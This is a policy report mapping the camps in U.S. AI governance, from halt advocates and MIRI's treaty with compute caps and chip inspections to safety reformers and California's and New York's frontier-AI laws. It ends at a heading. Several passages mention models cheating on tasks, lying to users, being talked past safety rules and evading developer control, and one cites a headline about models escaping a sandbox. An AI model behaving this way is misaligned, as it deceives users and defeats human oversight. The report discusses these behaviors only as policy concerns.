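# The main ideological camps in U.S. AI governance and their theories of change

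## What counts as a camp and what a theory of change is

AI governance is the laws, agency rules, court decisions and company policies that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, executives, investors, scientists, civil-rights lawyers, unions and politicians of both parties all try to shape it. They disagree about which dangers matter most as well as how strict the rules should be. Some expect human extinction unless governments stop the most advanced work. Others worry most about a few companies holding power over everyone else, China pulling ahead, or rules delaying cures and economic growth. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), an NPR guide, describes "a range of competing voices and ideologies" in a debate that many people see as having only two sides.

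A camp is a loose group of people who agree on what is at stake in AI and prefer the same remedy, though they may differ on nearly everything else. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* defines a "tribe" more strictly. A tribe's members see AI as something larger than a new product or a day job, share core beliefs, feel camaraderie, and share events, funders or online forums.

By that test, Justen leaves out people who hold the ordinary-technology view, that AI is important but will spread and be controlled much as electricity and the internet were, because nobody lobbies or runs conferences for it. Justen also leaves out the China hawks, whose first priority is keeping a strategic lead over China. Nearly everyone in Washington says "beat China", some to argue for withholding advanced chips and some to argue for selling them. These omissions make sense in a study of social scenes, but a study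 of policy should include both groups, because an argument can influence a vote even if nobody runs conferences for it.

### Five questions

The term "theory of change" comes from the planning of social programs. In the Aspen Institute handbook *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, Anderson defines it as an explanation of how a group expects to reach a shared long-term goal. Planners work backward from the goal to the preconditions that are each necessary and together sufficient to reach it. They match each precondition with an action that would bring it about and a sign of success, then write down the assumptions that connect the steps.

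Anderson wrote for neighborhood groups with a facilitator in the room. Political camps seldom do this exercise, and they have opponents working to break the chain, so an observer usually has to piece their theories together from manifestos, bills and spending. Five questions are enough for that:

1. What is the problem?
2. Which lever matters most?
3. Who must pull it?
4. By what steps does the outcome follow?
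5. Which assumptions must hold along the way?

One example is a rule that developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, must publish safety plans. Companies that build these models are called frontier labs. The problem is that a new model might help someone make a weapon, or might act outside its operators' control. The lever is a disclosure law, which a legislature must pass.

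| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A legislature passes the rule | It survives lobbying, a possible veto, the courts and any conflicting federal law |
| Developers write down how they test and restrain their models | The plan describes what engineers really do, in enough detail to check |
| Outsiders compare the plan with the company's conduct | Someone outside has the skill, the time and a view of what happens inside |
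| A gap between plan and conduct costs the company something | The cost exceeds the gain from cutting corners |
| The company takes more care, and serious accidents become rarer | Known precautions work, and the danger comes from companies that the rule covers |

Publication alone does little to ensure that anyone checks what companies disclose or that companies pay for harms they cause. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes SB 1047, a California bill that would have added independent audits and liability for harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, put a lighter burden on companies and strengthened protections for whistleblowers, who can also tell outsiders what happens inside companies.

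People reject this chain at different points. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, will deny that known precautions work. A civil-rights lawyer may say the plans address the wrong problem. An investor could accept every step and still think the delay does more harm than the accidents would.

### Who can make the rules

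Congress passes statutes, which the president may sign or veto. The president can also direct federal agencies by executive order, but only within the powers that the Constitution or Congress grants. Agencies turn statutes into detailed regulations, usually after inviting public comment. States pass their own laws, and courts can strike down or narrow any of these laws, orders and regulations.

Commenting on regulation is itself a way to influence it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that commenters give U.S. agencies. It takes up an older worry about "information capture," in which regulated companies gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

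Preemption is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The president cannot simply order it. According to Justen, Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to Mitchell's (2026) article in the conservative Daily Signal, *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*.

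Still, the executive branch can do a lot with powers it already has. In June 2026, an executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, the federal rules on what may go abroad, to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the AI lab Anthropic (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the ban.

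Whoever writes the rule must also say which models it covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A numerical threshold is attractive because a company can tell in advance whether the rule applies to it. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, object that such a threshold equates scale with danger and neglects what happens once a model is in use.

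### The published maps

Several writers have sorted the participants into camps, but they divide them differently. In 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders identified three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain also counts three, though not the same three, and the Berkman Klein Center used his grouping to frame *AI Triad*, a public discussion in November 2025. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three "imaginaries", or shared visions of a desirable future. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, maps the political camps most fully and includes results from the November elections.

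| Map | Groups | Kept apart | Run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | National-security arguments and all others | Military and commercial motives |
| Zittrain, at the Berkman Klein Center | Accelerationists, safetyists, skeptics | Enthusiasts and both kinds of critic | Critics of corporate power and people who find AI ordinary |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Existential-risk proponents, accelerationists, critical AI scholars | Faith in global coordination, in markets and in affected communities | Everyone who fears catastrophe |
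| Justen | AI safety, ethics and bias, Tech Right, MAGA base | Investors and populists around Trump | AI ethics and the wider anti-AI left |
| Gage | Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists, Pragmatists | AI ethics and left populism | Halting AI and regulating it |

The most important division for policy is between people who want to halt superintelligence and people who want to regulate the companies building toward it, but none of these maps treats them as separate groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev use a single text to represent everyone worried about extinction, and its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a global "off switch". Yet the safety speaker at Zittrain's event, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked for transparency, outside audits and testing before release, according to Alma Mater's *AI Triad*, a report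 of the discussion. The two proposals rely on different measures and different actors. Justen and Gage both describe the disagreement, but as one within AI safety.

The label "skeptic" covers two different positions. The event's skeptic was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who argued that AI's current path concentrates power in a few giant companies and needs to change. Tran also applies the label to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers best known for the ordinary-technology view. A person can hold both opinions, but whether AI is exceptional and whether its owners are too powerful are separate questions. In an earlier edition of the guide, Gage uses this distinction to separate the AI Populists, who start from who has power, from other factions, which start from what AI is.

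The number of camps depends partly on what the count is for. Müller-Perron and a co-author find just two coalitions in the policy fights of the Biden years, one for minimal regulation and one for stricter controls. That count is about right for explaining why a bill stalls. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* explains why two camps are too few to describe the arguments. It identifies three positions, and on almost every important issue two of them agree against the third. "Doomers" and "boosters" agree that AI is advancing very fast, "realists" and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now, and doomers and realists agree that the risks are serious. The Internet Governance Project, which itself favors leaving digital technology to the market, sorts stories instead of people, and observes that many of the big players tell both the story of catastrophe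 and the story of a race with China.

Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three of their groups describe a future that is more or less fixed unless the group's own remedy prevails, which they call determinism. This criticism is only half convincing, because any theory of change says that things will go badly, or less well, without the intervention. The criticism does fit the further claim that only one intervention could work, but the comparison uses one manifesto per group and so probably shows each group at its most absolute.

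All these mapmakers chose their groups by judgment. An independent analyst instead used software to look for groups among people who discuss AI on Twitter. The analyst picked about 50 accounts by hand, traced whom they followed, and ranked the growing network by a score in which a follow from a prominent account counts for more. A language model rated how much each person wrote about AI. The analyst left out organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, then took the top 740 or so accounts and about 400,000 of their tweets since March 2023. Clustering of AI-written summaries of each person's views produced five groups:

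- a pragmatic safety establishment
- people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default
- lab-minded believers in ever larger models
- advocates of open models that anyone may download
- skeptics who want attention on present harms

Here the people who want a halt do form a separate cluster from the people who want better institutions. That is some evidence that the division is real, though the language model's output may well reflect familiar stereotypes. A bigger weakness is that the starting set was hand-picked, so a union organizer or a state senator whom people in this network don't follow could not appear in it. The clustering also shows no populists or China hawks.

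This report distinguishes seven camps. Halt advocates want law or treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Safety reformers accept that companies will build frontier AI and want binding rules, testing and public expertise to keep it safe. Accelerationists hold that faster progress does the most good and that most new rules would do harm. Accountability groups, which Schneier and Sanders call "reformers", are civil-rights, labor, consumer and research organizations concerned with present harms and corporate power. Populists on the left or right see a conflict between ordinary people and the companies and elites who control AI. The ordinary-technology view and the China hawks also count as camps here, whether or not "tribe" describes them well.

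### Why a job title is a poor guide

Researchers are split across camps, and so are labs and investors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, warn of human extinction, while Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, has focused her career on the harms AI does now. Among investors, Marc Andreessen wrote the accelerationists' best-known manifesto. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a large backer of AI safety work.

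People at the same company can fund opposing sides. Gage reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future. This network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) wants one federal law in place of state rules. The earlier edition of Gage's guide lists another OpenAI employee as the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, which aims to make AI-industry money a political liability.

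Party is not a much better guide. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren fought a ban on state AI laws alongside the Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground with libertarians on surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). People also change camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the most prominent advocate of a halt, wrote around 1998 that reaching superhuman AI as fast as possible was the meaning of life for the time being.

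### Labels and money

Names for camps can harden the divisions they describe. Justen chose "tribe" because it is unflattering, and asks readers not to join one. When Zittrain had his audience hum for the position they favored, some people hummed for more than one and some were unsure. Shared words add to the problem. Gage notes that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, and that the Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture. Snover, an engineer with a fellowship at the Berkman Klein Center, proposes asking whether each dispute is about values, facts or how to interpret the facts. This helps with honest misunderstandings but is less useful when a participant benefits from the confusion.

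Schneier and Sanders argued in 2023 that some talk of national security had a financial motive, and that the rules big AI companies were requesting would be expensive for start-ups to follow. The suspicion is fair, but donors can also fund views they already hold. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was skeptical at first, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. AI risk became a formal focus of its grants only in 2016, after a change of mind, and those grants have since passed $530 million. A donor's name is a reason to check an argument's assumptions, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

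The people who classify these camps have views and affiliations of their own. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where he works. Schneier and Sanders openly side with the reformers in their classification and want a publicly run AI developer to compete with the companies. Gage's employer, the Higher Ground Institute (2026), advertises its "Progressive AI Lab" for campaigns and organizers. The Berkman Klein Center gave each of its three camps a speaker, but its executive director, Alexander Pascal, worked on AI policy in the Biden administration and argues against treating AI as a category that needs its own policy vocabulary, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*. Tran held a fellowship with an AI safety group. Oldenburg and Papyshev, academics in Copenhagen and Hong Kong, name no funder and argue for a pragmatism that rejects all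 three of the imaginaries they describe.

None of them is an accelerationist, so every map shows accelerationists as their critics or rivals see them. The best check is to read what accelerationists write about themselves.

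## Stopping the development of superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put the case for a halt most starkly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. MIRI's technical governance team has since drafted a treaty to prevent that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defend the treaty with an argument that comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

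1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make it safe.
3. Competing companies and countries won't stop on their own.
4. So states must forbid it by agreement and check that everyone complies.

The first premise doesn't depend on a particular date, though how soon AI will transform society is itself widely disputed. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. They think such AI could then produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. They argue for acting now mainly because nobody can predict how large a training run must be before the resulting model is dangerous, so a government that waits for clear signs may act too late.

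The second premise is about how companies make these systems. An automated process adjusts up to trillions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than engineers writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can read from those numbers why the model made a choice, or write a goal into them by hand. Users can still talk models past their safety rules, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues argue that if companies can't solve these problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones, where a failure would leave nobody able to try again. The worry is reasonable, but a model that cheats on a coding test is only evidence that training is unreliable. It doesn't establish whether a much stronger model would pursue lasting aims of its own and have the means to disempower humanity.

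The market-minded Internet Governance Project describes the fear of superintelligence as a story about "an autonomous, omnipotent life form". Halt advocates reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, since the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely. But the 10% figure is an opinion, and most respondents to the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite gave lower odds. In that survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Even a 2% chance would be an extraordinary risk, so skeptics have to be confident that the chance is tiny. Halt advocates still have to show that a ban would reduce it.

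Few people dispute the third premise. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Internet Governance Project, which is critical of the idea, grants that the signers understood why a company can't slow down by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed slowing progress, though not a permanent ban.

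### From a pause letter to a call for prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that this was too little and that "we need to shut it all down." The leading labs went on training larger models. A few weeks later the heads of several of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Justen describes two reactions to these warnings. Researchers who study bias and discrimination asked why speculative dangers were getting all the attention, and a new pro-technology movement dismissed the dangers as fantasies.

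The pause letter had called on companies to make a sacrifice with no way of knowing whether their rivals were making it too. Later proposals put national governments in charge. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft from that November, drew on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The Future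 of Life Institute has counted 71,390 signatures. The statement is short enough for people who agree on little else to sign, but its brevity also leaves open who would declare a consensus and who would enforce the ban.

The institute's own poll of 2,000 U.S. adults found that 64% agreed with this position and 5% supported the status quo, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The 64% combined people who would wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable with people who would never allow it. The institute has a stake in the result, and the poll is weaker evidence of how many people would accept the downsides of a ban. By MIRI's own account, these include losing useful AI that would otherwise be built, losses on financial markets and the end of the U.S. lead.

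### Lobbying, marches and blockades

The nonprofit ControlAI directs most of its work at legislators. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour describe its theory of change in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. In their account, lawmakers and the public would learn that superintelligence could kill everyone, and together they would press the officials who handle national security and foreign affairs. Once enough governments treated a ban as a top priority, they would form a coalition strong enough to negotiate one and bring in the holdouts.

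Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI think the main obstacle is a simple lack of awareness, because most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain the risk. They run their outreach like a sales operation, ending each briefing by asking the lawmaker to sign a public statement. They talk only about extinction because they think a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures. For the same reason, ControlAI doesn't support moratoriums on data centers.

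ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, with more than 125 supporters in Britain and 30 in Canada. Its newer American effort, with about one staff member, reached 18 members of Congress in person in five months, about 3% of Congress, and more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI also says it has helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to elected officials.

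These are good results for a small staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 125 British signatures from a little over 160 meetings by May 2026, with 93 of the signatures from Westminster and the rest from the devolved legislatures. But a legislator gives up little by signing. Britain has also provided an early test of whether legislators' support can move the executive to act. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, and the government declined.

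In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. Readers objected that the only support for these odds was a footnote calling them mostly "gut feeling". The odds are best read as measuring the founders' confidence. They are optimistic because almost nobody wants to die, so a ban should meet less organized resistance than abortion or drug laws do. That reasoning holds only for people who already accept the second premise, since everyone else sees a proposal to stop a very valuable industry.

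PauseAI, a volunteer movement with national branches, promotes the demand through public protests. About 300 people marched through London at the peak of a February 2026 protest that it organized with a group called Pull the Plug, and the organizers counted 500 over the whole day, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A PauseAI protest the summer before had drawn a few dozen. The London marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly endorse a pause, which PauseAI (2026) presents as a first step toward binding international rules. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco the next month with a more specific demand, that each company promise to stop if all the other leading labs stop too. Such a promise is easy to make because it binds no company until all of them have made it. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development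 pause* (2026) lists former lab employees among the San Francisco marchers.

PauseAI also lobbies. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes a conference in Washington where volunteers took a lobbying workshop, met with congressional offices and then protested outside the Capitol. Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, deliberately breaks the law, and police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Activists who risk jail are hard to dismiss as insincere, but they also make it easier for opponents to call the whole camp extreme, which makes it harder for lobbyists to win over cautious senators.

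### The American and Chinese decisions

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill with Representative Greg Casar would make the ban permanent and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

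Current employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is hard to apply because models already outperform people at many tasks, and a developer may not know what a system can do until after training it.

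At the United Nations that month, President Trump instead rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement* with demands that any country could act on without waiting for a treaty, including licenses, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI. Aguirre would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply even if their own governments signed no agreement.

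In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, and planned a dialogue on AI for November. The agenda for the dialogue included sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of this limits what either country may train, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on returning that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Still, whatever the two presidents intend, the talks resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with confidence-building and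 transparency and adds limits later.

The obvious objection to a ban is that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Scher and colleagues add that a ban would also serve China's interests, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that inspections could make an agreement work without trust. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

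Whether China would comply with an agreement to stop developing superintelligence depends a lot on what its leaders believe. If they think superintelligence would kill them, they have little reason to cheat. If they think they could control it, a secret project becomes most valuable when everyone else has stopped, and American officials would face the same temptation. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on what missiles do when they negotiated arms control, but American and Chinese leaders may not agree on what superintelligence would do.

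### How inspectors would check a halt

Computation is easier to measure than intelligence, so MIRI's draft limits the total number of operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Free |

The ban would apply to training runs above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would prohibit training a comparable model. People could still use existing models.

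Enforcement relies on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Intelligence agencies and police would first look for existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers. Governments would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data-center chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were running finished models or training new ones, until engineers had built tamper-resistant devices that could make this check on the chip.

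The cutoff of 16 makes rough sense. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need around four years to reach the prohibited scale. But they would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks, so a small lab could do some training that requires approval without anyone noticing.

Much of this technology is unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint study by researchers in several countries including China, discusses checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It finds that these checks vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the United States and China could accept them.

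Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the scheme than hidden chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and would need no approval soon after. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI's team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

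Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself. Governments would forbid work that advances general AI, but exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They would also interview researchers able to do the forbidden work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. This is the weakest part of the plan because ideas are harder to detect than data centers, whose power use others can measure. Delay would weaken it further, because if a model that can do much of AI research already exists when the treaty takes effect, inspectors would also have to control how people use finished models. That would require far more intrusive rules.

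### Who would hold the power

Inspectors in data centers, lists of researchers and limits on what scientists may study would give any government dangerous tools. The treaty would also put the United States and China at the head of an executive council with authority over everyone else's computing, though other states could join it later. If a country kept building, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to other means of disrupting the work. In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky more bluntly called for willingness to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

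Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the system but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, joint control and transparency could limit abuse. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker for those who think it is decades away or impossible, since they would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a danger they consider remote or nonexistent.

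The halt could also last decades, according to Scher and colleagues. They suggest lifting it after alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has had years of proven success. Throughout that time, leaders would have to judge whether anyone was cheating. If they came to suspect a secret project, they might abandon the treaty and try to build superintelligence first.

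## Regulating frontier developers step by step

Safety reformers share much of the halt advocates' fear, but they expect companies to build frontier AI anyway. They try to lower the odds of catastrophe through law, testing and public expertise. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind two of this camp's best-known bills, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download AI models, many of them made abroad. In September 2026, Wiener joined other lawmakers in asking frontier companies to slow down, but he did not call for the full pause that Bernie Sanders wants.

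The boundary between the two camps depends on how dangerous people expect the next models to be. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's frontier models to airplanes, which regulators test and can ground. He allows that later systems may be more like weaponizable nuclear materials and need stricter rules.

### Funders, evaluators and campaigners

The camp's most influential funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By Justen's count, its AI grants since 2016 average a little over $50 million a year, about what ControlAI seeks for its campaign.

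Other organizations divide the work. Encode and the Secure AI Project promote bills. METR and Redwood Research study how models behave and investigate when something goes wrong, while the Midas Project checks whether companies keep their promises. Researchers at GovAI and the Carnegie Endowment advise the officials who carry out the laws.

People move easily between these jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a guide to carrying out SB 53, California's transparency law. Of its 13 authors, two have since joined Coefficient Giving, one Anthropic, and one the California emergency office that receives companies' incident reports. An adviser to the guide went to OpenAI. These moves bring scarce skills into government, but they also mean that the people who write the rules often know those who fund research on them and those who have to obey them.

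### Transparency first, stronger duties later

Amodei, whose company these rules bind, explains the reasoning behind them. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might eventually help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself threaten humanity. But nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it, so a detailed law could have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use that evidence to write stricter rules against the dangers that had proved real.

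Ziosi and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in useless rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own precautions and public bodies check them. The theory's last step is for government to build or hire enough expertise to know when a company is wrong.

Amodei thinks it is time for stronger duties. Anthropic now proposes mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

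Step-by-step regulation can work only if the early laws expose facts that companies would rather keep quiet, those facts then alarm enough people, and legislators act before the alarm fades.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in 2024, would have imposed stronger duties from the start. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to determine whether those models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have needed an outside audit every year and a kill switch to shut a model down in an emergency.

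Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI's leaders opposed it. According to Mission Local, some technology executives called its premise "science fiction", and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical".

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his veto message, in which he objected that a law for only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". That reason looks odd in hindsight, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The bigger change was that SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and kill switch.

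### What California and New York require

Civil-society, labor and AI safety groups supported SB 53, as did Anthropic, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other trade associations, including TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the law, defines two categories of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

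Every frontier developer must:

- publish a report with each new model that covers its intended uses and any general restrictions on them
- report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
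- refrain from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days
- summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators in each model's report
- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months

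"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading its developer's or user's control.

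Only large developers face the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of the developer's revenue in the previous year.

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakness to technology industry lobbying. One late change limited who counts as a whistleblower. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the final wording protects employees in critical safety roles but not freelancers, board members or thousands of other staff.

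New York's RAISE Act was weakened even more before it became law. Legislators passed a version with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before she signed the bill in December 2025 (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)). A threshold of $500 million in revenue replaced one based on computing costs, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

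Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* is the source for the penalties in the table, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* is the source for the missing protections.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
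| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protections | For staff who handle critical risks | None |
| Compulsory outside audits | None | None |
| Registration and oversight fees | None | Yes |

New York's most important addition may be an office in its Department of Financial Services. The office will register large developers, charge them fees to pay for oversight, write regulations and publish annual reports on AI risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Developers must renew their disclosures every two years and may face fines of $1,000 a day for missing or false ones, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk. New York will have staff whose job is to fill in the law's details, whereas California's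 legislature must pass another bill to change SB 53's definitions.

### A hack that nobody had to report

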